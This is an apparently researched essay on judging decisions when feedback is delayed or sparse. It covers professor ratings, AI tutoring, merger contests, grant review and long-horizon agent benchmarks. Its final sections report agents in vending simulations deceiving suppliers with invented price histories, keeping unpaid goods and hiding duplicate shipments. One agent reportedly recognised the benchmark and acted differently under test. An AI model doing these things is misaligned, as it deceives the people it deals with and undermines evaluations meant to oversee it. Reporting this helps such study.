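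Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007 to estimate how each calculus professor affected scores in calculus and in later courses. A professor one standard deviation above average raised calculus scores by only about 0.05 student standard deviations, or roughly half a point out of 100. Professors' effects on later scores varied by about the same amount.

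However, different professors seemed to do well on the two measures. Those with more than three years of teaching experience ranked 0.79 standard deviations (of the professors' estimated effects) lower on calculus scores and 0.66 higher on later scores. Students' ratings of how well a professor helped them learn had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the professor's effect on calculus scores and −0.31 with the effect on later scores. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

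Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it, while others covered the underlying ideas. Students with disappointing calculus grades may also have worked harder afterwards, in which case the experienced professors deserve less credit.

The estimates for individual professors are very noisy. The average professor in the data taught about seven classes of 20 students. Given the variation Carrell and West found among classes and students, estimating a professor's effect on calculus scores from seven classes would leave an error of about 0.09 standard deviations, nearly twice the typical difference between professors.

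The noise also makes the negative correlations less certain than they look. Carrell and West ranked the professors on both measures and found a correlation of −0.68 between the rankings. But their direct estimate of how the two effects vary together implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a confidence interval that includes strongly positive values.

The ranking method may explain much of the difference. Some classes do unexpectedly well for reasons unrelated to the professor, and in these data that luck carried over almost completely from calculus to later courses. When a professor's classes do well in both, the method therefore attributes most of it to luck. When they do well in calculus but badly later, luck cannot explain the contrast, so the method attributes it to the professor, as a positive effect on calculus and a negative effect later. The two rankings can therefore look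 like opposites even if the true effects are unrelated. The same problem affects the ratings, because anything that correlates with a high estimated effect on calculus will tend to correlate with a low estimated effect later.

In an earlier version of the study, Carrell and West (2008) used different methods and covered more subjects. They also found that professors whose students did best in the first mathematics course had students who did worse in later ones, and that experienced professors in mathematics and science showed the same pattern as before. In the humanities, professors' experience and rank had almost no relationship with results. Across all subjects, ratings were very poor predictors of later achievement, but this version did not call them negative predictors. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the ratings failed to identify the professors whose students did well later,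 but less certain that higher ratings went with worse later results.

Researchers elsewhere have rarely had random assignment and compulsory later courses, so their evidence is less direct. Carrell and West cite Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), who found at another university that instructors' ratings affected whether students dropped a course or took more courses in the subject. Bettinger and Long (2006) found that part-time instructors increased students' interest in further courses, while Ehrenberg and Zhang (2005) found that such instructors reduced graduation rates. A popular teacher may benefit students by making them want to continue, which the Air Force study could not detect because its students had to take the later courses.

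### AI tutors and tests without AI

Experiments with AI tutors can compare how students feel with how much they learn, without having to estimate the quality of individual teachers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran one in a Turkish high school in late 2023 with nearly 1,000 students. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Some classes practised with only their books. Others had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the classes without AI gives:

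| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no clear difference to exam scores. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

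Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues tested it with that question, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems where it tended to make logical errors, students scored lower in practice but showed no clear further loss on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students using the tool as a crutch. GPT Base ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model, but students could rely on a newer model that gets every answer right at least as easily.

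Students took the exam minutes after the practice, so the delay in feedback was very short. Their opinions were a poor guide to their learning, even though testing them without laptops could give a better measure the same morning.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, waited longer and got a different result. They had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead about a week later. They also rated their enjoyment of the task 13% higher. Students who mainly had AI draft text wrote better essays at first, but that advantage disappeared when they wrote without it a week later. Because students chose how to use AI, those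 who used it this way may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November. Their collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. They found that AI tends to help learning more when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Students often report a better experience without learning more. Three of the experiments they summarise show how varied the relationship can be:

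| What researchers compared | How students felt | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hints before the answer, rather than the answer at once (199 US college students) | More encouraged and independent | Less |
| A chatbot rather than Excel for analysing physics data (50 student teachers) | Enjoyed it more | No clear difference |
| An AI study platform rather than a digital textbook (58 US high school students) | Better experience | More, including 3 to 7 days later |

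In the first experiment, the hints felt more encouraging and took more mental effort, but students learned more when they got the answer and an explanation immediately. So students don't necessarily learn more from a lesson that feels hard, either.

The wider evidence is more favourable to AI than the Turkish experiment. The economist David Deming read 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. But in *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) also warns that letting AI do the thinking creates an "illusion of mastery". The delays before testing have also been short. Walker and colleagues found gains lasting up to a week, but no evidence yet on whether they last much longer. Nobody has followed AI-tutored students into the next year's courses the way Carrell and West followed the calculus students.

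### Following a chatbot's advice

Personal advice is harder to assess than teaching because there is no exam, and a person who takes advice to leave a job never finds out how staying would have gone. A randomised experiment can at least compare groups of people. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one in July 2025, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). In it, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

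By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60% even for the most consequential advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies (0.09 points, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

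The advice brought no measurable benefit beyond that of a chat about hobbies, and no lasting harm. But a company that judged the chatbot by user satisfaction could easily have concluded that the advice worked. People who had followed it rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was the same in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes may have been both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better anyway.

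The experiment has important limits. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, each had only one conversation, and a filter removed the few replies that might have been harmful. Three weeks is a short time to judge career advice, and the benefit of a useful tip about a sore back may not show up in general well-being.

Chatbots trained to please may be more likely to give advice that feels good but does harm. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of AI relationship advice, cites a benchmark on which several models gave more flattering advice than people did. In a Stanford (2026) report on that research, Cheng, one of the researchers, worries that such advice makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, even though friction can be productive in a healthy relationship. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to follow advice from more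 flattering conversations, but this finding was exploratory and the flattery may not have been the cause.

### When satisfaction is a good guide

Satisfaction is a good measure of quality when people feel the result soon and can compare it with the alternative. Someone with a bad back who tries two office chairs for a week each will probably choose the better one, and few experts could choose better. Repeating an experience helps much less if people can't compare it with an alternative. The Turkish students attended four sessions, but each class had the same kind of help in all four, so the students never saw how they would have done with another kind.

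Contractor and Reyes's students judged better. Those who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't overestimated it. The groups that gained most also thought they had gained most. They may have learned this from using AI, but people who are generally optimistic about AI will also be right whenever it happens to help.

Sometimes enjoyment is a large part of what the person wants. If a chat about hobbies leaves someone cheerful for an evening, it has largely succeeded, and nobody needs to check its effects three weeks later.

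Low ratings may also be more useful than high ones. A lecture that nobody can follow teaches very little, and students can report that the same day. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI assistant that undermined college students' engagement and also hurt their grades, so in that case low engagement was a useful warning. In the earlier formula, including some terrible teachers increases the variation in ability, which makes the correlation between ratings and later results more likely to be positive. Ratings can therefore help a school find a teacher who should not be teaching, even if the school can't use them to predict which of two competent calculus professors will leave students better prepared for aeronautics.

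## Strategic and research decisions: few trials and no second run

A company that buys its largest rival does so once, whereas a school can collect results from many classes before it decides how well a teacher teaches. The result of the purchase takes years to emerge, and nobody sees how the company would have done without it. If the company's shares fall by a fifth over the next three years, the purchase may have been a mistake, or it may have prevented a worse fall.

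Waiting longer does not help a company judge a strategic decision, because it never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Averaging over many similar decisions can show roughly how much difference such a decision makes, but few companies make enough of them. A research director who commits a laboratory to one line of work for five years has much the same problem.

### Kind and wicked environments

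The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early 20th-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would fall ill. The predictions were always right because the physician's unwashed hands were spreading the disease.

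Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases people learn from with the cases they later judge. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. Strategic decisions usually have both problems, because a company sees results only for the projects it approved, and those projects received its money and its best staff.

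*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment and Klein had long studied skilled experts, but they agreed on both conditions. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both, and some could detect an infection before blood tests did. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition, and Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

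People can learn despite chance if they get enough trials. A good poker player often loses a hand, but skill shows in the results over thousands of hands. A chief executive may need as much judgment as a poker player but make only three major strategic decisions in a career, so chance can obscure whether that judgment was good.

Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. Financial and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on some short-term tasks, which can make them overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

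### Companies that lost a bidding contest

Mergers occasionally show roughly what would have happened otherwise. When two companies compete to buy the same target, the loser's later performance suggests how the winner would have done if it had lost. Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2012), in *Winning by Losing*, applied this comparison to contests among US companies from 1985 to 2012. They concentrated on the 56 longest, which took about 13 months on average, because a long contest suggests that either side could have won. In short contests, one bidder often withdrew soon after a rival appeared, perhaps because it valued the target much less.

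The two sides were similar before the contest. Their share prices had moved closely together for three years, and so had analysts' forecasts of their earnings. But from the start of the contest to three years after the merger, the winners' returns were 24 percentage points lower than the losers' (p = 0.03). The gap was 35 points in the 43 contests that newspaper reports confirmed, and 14 points in a broader set of 92 that included other countries.

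The harm from the mergers was visible only because the winners could be compared with the losers. The losers beat the stock market, and the winners might have done so too without the mergers. The winners did almost exactly as well as the market, so an analyst who compared them only with the market would have concluded that the mergers made no difference.

Investors' first reactions were no better a guide. Over the three days around the first bid, the eventual winner's shares fell by an average of 1.1%, which could easily be chance. The mergers that investors reacted to more favorably turned out slightly worse, though that could also be chance. Investors do seem to have noticed something later, because the losing bidders' shares rose by 1.8% when those bidders withdrew.

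A company could hardly have learned this from its own mergers. The winner did better than the loser in 34% of the contests, and the published p-value implies that the difference between them had a standard deviation of roughly 80 percentage points. With that much variation, a company would need about 90 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 24 points.

The 24-point gap is the cost of winning compared with losing to a rival, which may differ from the cost of merging compared with no merger at all. For example, if a merger reduces competition, the loser may be able to raise its prices too. Malmendier and colleagues doubt that this matters, since companies that stood to gain from losing would not fight so hard to win. Their argument assumes chief executives act in their shareholders' interests, which the study's findings give some reason to question.

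The finding may also be out of date. In contests before 2000, the winners did 55 points worse than the losers, but in later contests they did 14 points better, which is consistent with no effect. Malmendier and colleagues suggest that the decline of hostile takeovers explains part of the change.

Even three years after the merger may have been too soon to judge. The winners' operating cash flow kept pace with the losers', but their net debt rose from about 12% to 20% of their market value. Investors may have lowered the share price because they expected the debt to cause trouble later. A share price is largely a forecast of future profits, so it was still an early signal.

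### What grant reviewers can predict

Agencies that fund research make enough decisions to study statistically. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score each proposal, and the agency mostly funds the best-scored ones until the money runs out. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of funding methods, describes an analysis of more than 130,000 funded grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These differences remained after adjustment for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the scores reflected more than the applicant's reputation.

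Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants scored in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant were picked from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

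The two analyses agree more than they appear to. The average grant in the full data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 15% is therefore about 44 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between score and citations, so here too the score explains less than 1% of the variation. An agency that funds thousands of projects should still care about a 15% improvement in the average, but the score is almost no help in predicting how a single project will turn out.

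Funded grants are also a harsh test of reviewers. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that the panels have already removed most of the weaker proposals. This lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes among those that remain, as it does for the company that discards every visibly faulty patch. The few funded proposals with worse scores are not typical of proposals with such scores, and the NIH negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found. The project scientists carry out may therefore be better than the one the panel scored.

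Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of proposals and let a lottery choose among them, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for one type of grant. A lottery would also supply some of the missing comparison. If chance decides which good proposals get money, the agency can estimate what its funding achieved by comparing the later work of funded and unfunded applicants.

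### Citations as an early signal

Both NIH analyses measure a grant's results by citations, but a citation shows only that another researcher referred to the work. The NIH exists to improve health, and a discovery may take decades to lead to a treatment. A paper can also collect citations because its topic is fashionable. The analyses counted citations up to 2013, so the most recent grants were followed for only about five years.

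Judging work over a short period is especially misleading when the work is unusual. In a VoxEU article, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan describe a study of about 1.06 million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave it a higher score the less related the journals were. Only 11% of the papers made any new combination. They called a paper "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

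After 14 years, a highly novel paper had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in its field and year than a comparable paper with no new combination. But when citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely to be in that group. Moderately novel papers were at a disadvantage for up to five years and clearly ahead only after nine.

New combinations of cited journals are a crude measure of novelty, because a paper with an original idea can have a conventional reference list. The delay still matters in practice because, as Wang and colleagues note, standard indicators typically count citations over two or three years. Novel papers also owed their success mainly to citations from other fields, so a panel from their own field may be slow to recognise it.

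Reviewers can have a similar bias before the research starts. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 experts at a medical research university complete 2,130 evaluations of 150 grant proposals. A one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's novelty lowered its expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. If reviewers undervalue novel proposals and early citations undervalue novel papers, the citations will make the reviewers look right. An agency that checks its panels' decisions against citations after two years could become more confident in a mistake that both measures share.

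### Research ideas from people and from models

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by Si and colleagues, tested how well experts can judge a research idea before anyone tries it. In an earlier blind comparison, expert reviewers had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. In the new experiment, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, from either a person or the model, and reviewers rated the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the ratings changed:

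| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, the model's ideas scored higher on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. That final difference could be due to chance, but the model's ideas fell significantly more than the others on all four ratings.

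The first reviewers overrated the model's ideas in particular, so averaging more reviewers' ratings would not have corrected the error. Si and colleagues explain that people rating an idea often speculate about whether it will work, whereas those rating a finished project can look at the experimental results. The model may have been better at making an idea sound promising than at choosing one that would succeed.

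The experiment used models that are now old, and current ones may well propose better ideas. It also followed the ideas only as far as a finished project, so the second set of ratings came before anyone could know whether other researchers would build on the work.

Replacing the reviewers with a language model might introduce a different bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and emphasize novelty less than expert reviews do. A small pilot experiment is probably a better remedy, since it replaces some of the speculation with a result before anyone commits to the whole project.

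### Correct at once, important later

Mathematicians can know that a result is correct long before they know how important it is. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that lets a computer confirm the result almost at once, provided that the code states the intended theorem. Human readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

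No program can check importance in the same way. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), presents another result from that month, on the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the work must grow essentially with the square of the list's length. The new method, which an internal Anthropic model discovered, lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, this saves less than 2% of the steps.

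Theorists had relied on the assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and the result removes the basis for those arguments. It may take years to find out whether much faster methods exist for any of those problems, and whether anyone has a use for them.

Experts can still judge part of a result's importance immediately. When a problem has been famous for decades, mathematicians have usually worked out much of what a solution would imply. Importance is harder to judge when a paper answers a question nobody had asked, or when its main contribution is a method that others might use elsewhere.

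### What a reviewer can judge before the result

A reviewer of a strategy or research plan can check whether the evidence is real, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the plan considers serious alternatives. Kahneman and Klein also recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more objections when they assume the plan has failed, and the exercise brings out doubts they tend to suppress once their organisation has committed itself.

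Experts can reject some bad research soon after seeing it, rather than years later. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results as inadequate. There were only two cases, and these authors knew the questions unusually well.

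Choosing between plans that have no obvious fault is much harder. Malmendier and colleagues tested several features that a board might have checked before bidding, including the buyer's size and valuation, the price offered and whether the target was in a different industry. None significantly distinguished the better mergers from the worse. Hostile bids did worse, but there were few of them and the evidence was marginal. The study covered only 56 contests, so it could have missed other useful warning signs.

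Among funded NIH proposals in the best 20 percentiles, reviewers' scores explain about 1% of the variation in productivity. Extending the same relationship to include rejected proposals gives a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how scores relate to quality, so reviewers might foresee 4% to 16% of the variation among all applicants. Nobody can verify this estimate, because most of the rejected projects never received the money.

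A reviewer can also examine the decision-maker's calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One large decision cannot show this, but a reviewer can ask for probabilities of earlier events, such as whether key staff will stay for a year after a merger, and check how the person's past forecasts turned out. If events that someone calls 70% likely happen only half the time, a reviewer needs about 45 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. Collecting that many would take 45 years at one major decision a year, but less than a year at one forecast a week. An AI system can practise on thousands of questions that have already resolved.

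An adviser can also be well calibrated while knowing very little about the case at hand. In the 56 merger contests, an adviser who told every bidder that winning had a 66% chance of turning out worse than losing would have been perfectly calibrated. The bidders could have used the warning, but it would not have helped any of them tell whether their own merger would be an exception.

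## Projects spread over many sessions: which step caused the result

Unlike a merger, a large project may involve a hundred decisions that all share one result. Suppose an AI agent builds an online shop for a client in 100 sessions over six months. In session 4 it writes code that assumes every price is in dollars. In session 60 the client asks to sell in Europe, and the agent spends ten sessions removing the assumption. The shop opens late, and the client may blame the slow work after session 60, although the trouble began in session 4.

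Once the result arrives, the client still has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused it. This is the problem of attribution, and long projects do not always have it. Garg (2026), who heads a company that builds training environments for AI, points out in the talk *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* that adding independent tasks makes a run longer without making its steps depend on each other. Reformatting a huge workbook could take an analyst days, but a mistake in one cell does not affect the next. When an agent investigates why a website went down, misreading a log early on can misdirect every later step. METR's time horizons measure task length, which does not distinguish these two kinds of work.

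### How many projects it takes to find one decision's effect

Let a project's result be the sum of $K$ equally important, independent decisions, $R = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_K$, where each $d$ is the amount that one decision helped or hurt. If each $d$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $R$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{K}$, and the correlation between one decision and the result is

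$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma\sqrt{K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

By the rule used earlier for fund managers, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ takes about $7.84/r^2$ trials, which here is $7.84K$. With 100 decisions, the correlation is 0.1, and detecting one decision's effect takes about 780 finished projects. At six months each, these would take about 390 years one after another, and still six months if they all ran at once.

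If an analyst recorded every decision, the same 100 decisions came up in every project, and nothing else affected the result, about 100 projects would be enough to solve for all the effects at once. Real projects seldom involve the same 100 decisions, and other things do affect the result. If luck accounts for half of the variation in results, the correlation between a single decision and the result falls to 0.07, and the number of projects needed to detect that decision's effect doubles to about 1,570.

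Dependence between steps can obscure their effects more than luck does. Decisions tend to be good or bad together, for instance because the same capable agent made all of them. If every pair of decisions has a correlation of 0.1, a decision that matters has a correlation of 0.33 with the result, but a decision with no effect still has a correlation of 0.30 because it tends to accompany good ones. An analyst could remove this false correlation by choosing the option at random in each project. But the other 99 decisions would still vary together, which makes results vary more, so the analyst would need about 8,400 projects to detect the decision's effect.

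Some choices also matter only if a particular event happens later. If one client in ten ever wants to sell abroad, the dollar assumption's average effect is a tenth of its effect on those clients, and detecting it takes 100 times as many projects as it would if every client wanted to. An analyst who knew to look only at clients who expanded abroad would need ten times as many.

Copying a project partway through can reduce the count sharply. If the analyst saves everything just before the 90th decision and finishes the project twice, once with each option, the first 89 decisions are the same in both versions, so only the last ten add noise to the comparison.

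| Situation, with 100 equally important decisions | Finished runs for an 80% chance |
|---|---|
| Independent decisions, no luck | 780 |
| Luck accounts for half the variation | 1,570 |
| Other decisions correlated at 0.1, option chosen at random | 8,400 |
| Independent decisions, two branches from just before the 90th | 78 |

The 78 runs are 39 pairs, ideally taken from 39 different projects, since a choice that works in one situation may fail in another. Purtell (2025) recommends software that can save and restore an agent's environment, so that the agent can abandon a bad stretch of actions without losing the good work before it. Patel and colleagues compared agents building on human code with agents building on agent code, which is a short example of branching with one later task.

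Branching helps very little with the first decision, because all 99 later ones can still differ. A simulation can hold some of the randomness fixed. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a simulated software company, and each part of the simulation has its own random number generator. So if two runs start from the same seed, market research uncovers new groups of customers in the same order, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

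### Building on the same code again and again

Some benchmarks now let the consequences of an agent's choices build up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in total. The agent writes a program for the first stage and extends its own code at each later one. It can't see the tests or the conversation from earlier stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add two more programming languages in the second stage and another three in the fifth. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone may have to rewrite it twice.

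No agent has completed every stage of any problem in the published results. The leaderboard Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* includes newer models than the paper. Converted from percentages into counts, the best run for each of five recent models was:

| Model | Passed the stage's core tests | Passed all the stage's new tests | Also passed all earlier stages' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 136 of 196 | 62 | 32 |
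| GPT-5.6 Sol | 139 | 63 | 28 |
| Opus 5.5 | 145 | 58 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 129 | 57 | 29 |
| Fable 5.1 | 142 | 54 | 26 |

The older GPT-5.5 passed 29 stages by the strictest standard, so newer models have improved on it very little.

Across the models in the paper, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 65% at the start of a problem to 36% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. But the later stages may simply be harder. The benchmark never gives an agent a clean program partway through, so its results cannot show how much of the decline comes from the agent's own earlier code.

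One result suggests that untidy code is not the main cause. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid bloated code, complexity and repetition fell by roughly a quarter to a half, but the agents passed slightly fewer stages by the strictest standard. Either tidier code takes more than eight stages to improve results, or measures of complexity and repetition don't capture what makes code hard to extend, just as static metrics didn't in the comparison of human and agent code.

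*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses real projects instead. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a program and aims for a version its developers reached, on average, 233 days and 71 changes later. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the list of failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and another agent changes the code to meet them. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the published set has since grown to 226 tasks.

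After each round $i$, the code gets a score $a_i$, which is 1 if it passes as many tests as the target version, 0 if it is no better than the starting version and −1 if it passes none. The overall score over $N$ rounds is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i},$$

with $\gamma$ at or above 1, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. For example, an agent that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in three rounds has the same plain average as one that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 2$, the first agent gets 0.37 and the second gets 0.63.

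Agents made most of their progress in the first four rounds, probably because they met the easy requirements first. For 12 of the 20 models, breaking changes became more frequent in later rounds, though for 11 models each break tended to affect fewer tests. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. The paper is from March 2026, so these results do not cover current models.

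*EvoWeb* (2026) tested newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on sequences of ten requests for the same web application. It found that even the best of the 14 models it tested did not maintain high quality throughout a sequence.

### Running a simulated business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with \$500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with refunds, and its score is its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of \$15,515 over several runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of \$14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, \$10,537 for Grok 4.7 and \$9,235 for Opus 5.5, which made less than the older Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about \$63,000.

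In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), each small job was easy, but every model had runs that failed, for instance because the model forgot an order or misread a delivery date. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up.

CEO-Bench simulates a more complicated company. An agent starts with \$1 million and no customers, and has 500 simulated days to set prices, advertise, develop the product and negotiate contracts. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and dissatisfied customers leave later and damage the company's reputation. The score is the company's cash on the last day. Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished above \$1 million in their best runs, and all three did worse than a simple program following fixed rules. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base but lost all of it partway through, while Fable 5 kept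 a smaller one to the end.

Averaging five or six runs can be enough to rank models that differ widely, but that is far too few runs to find the effect of one decision among hundreds. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It lists benchmarks that also track progress during a run or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

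### Rating each session or only the end

Rating every session gives much more feedback, but it can miss conflicts between one session and another. Suppose that in session 10 the agent promises the shop's existing customers that their prices will stay the same until December. In session 70, before December, it raises all prices without a technical error. A reviewer who sees only session 70 gives it full marks, and customers discover the broken promise on their next bill. With a list of open promises, the reviewer could have caught the fault earlier.

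A plan that closes off options is harder to catch. The dollar assumption in session 4 passed every test anyone had reason to run, and a reviewer who noticed it could only guess whether the client would expand. Rating later sessions separately can also reward the agent for its own mistake, because each of the ten sessions spent removing the assumption may look like excellent work.

A final score counts the broken promise and the late opening if their effects appear before the end, but it gives no credit for good early work that a later step spoils. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra had 30 stages where everything new worked but something from an earlier stage did not. A score that counts only fully working programs treats these 30 the same as stages where nothing worked.

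Garg suggests marking a project spread over many sessions the way a teacher marks an exam. If the first answer is wrong, the teacher checks whether the later answers follow from it. This distinguishes one early mistake from a series of new ones. However, this method cannot show whether the early choice was good when its consequences are the only evidence.

Final scores also depend on when the task ends. Cash on day 500 doesn't measure what the company will earn afterward, so an agent could raise its score by cutting product development in the last weeks. A company with money in the bank and no customers can outscore one with loyal customers and slightly less cash. Including the customers' value in the score would help, but that value is a forecast of what they will pay later.

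### Simulated months and real ones

A month with little activity probably makes little difference to an AI agent, because a model does not forget just because time passes. The difficulty comes from the amount of material the agent has to process between making a promise and the day it falls due. A simulated year full of orders and emails can reproduce that difficulty quite well. But the developer sees the final balance as soon as the run ends, so the year-long delay applies only to the agent.

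These simulations are fast, but they can produce only the consequences their designers included. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A real supplier might discover this months later and sue. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also object that the language model playing the suppliers in Vending-Bench may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. They used explicit rules for almost everything in CEO-Bench, which makes the simulation harder for an agent to persuade but no less dependent on the designers' assumptions about customers. SWE-CI avoids part of this problem, because its requirements come from changes that real developers made over several months.

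Agents may also behave differently if they know the year is simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from its paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices, and it finished 12th. That rank may understate how well it would run a real machine, though its caution may have had another cause.

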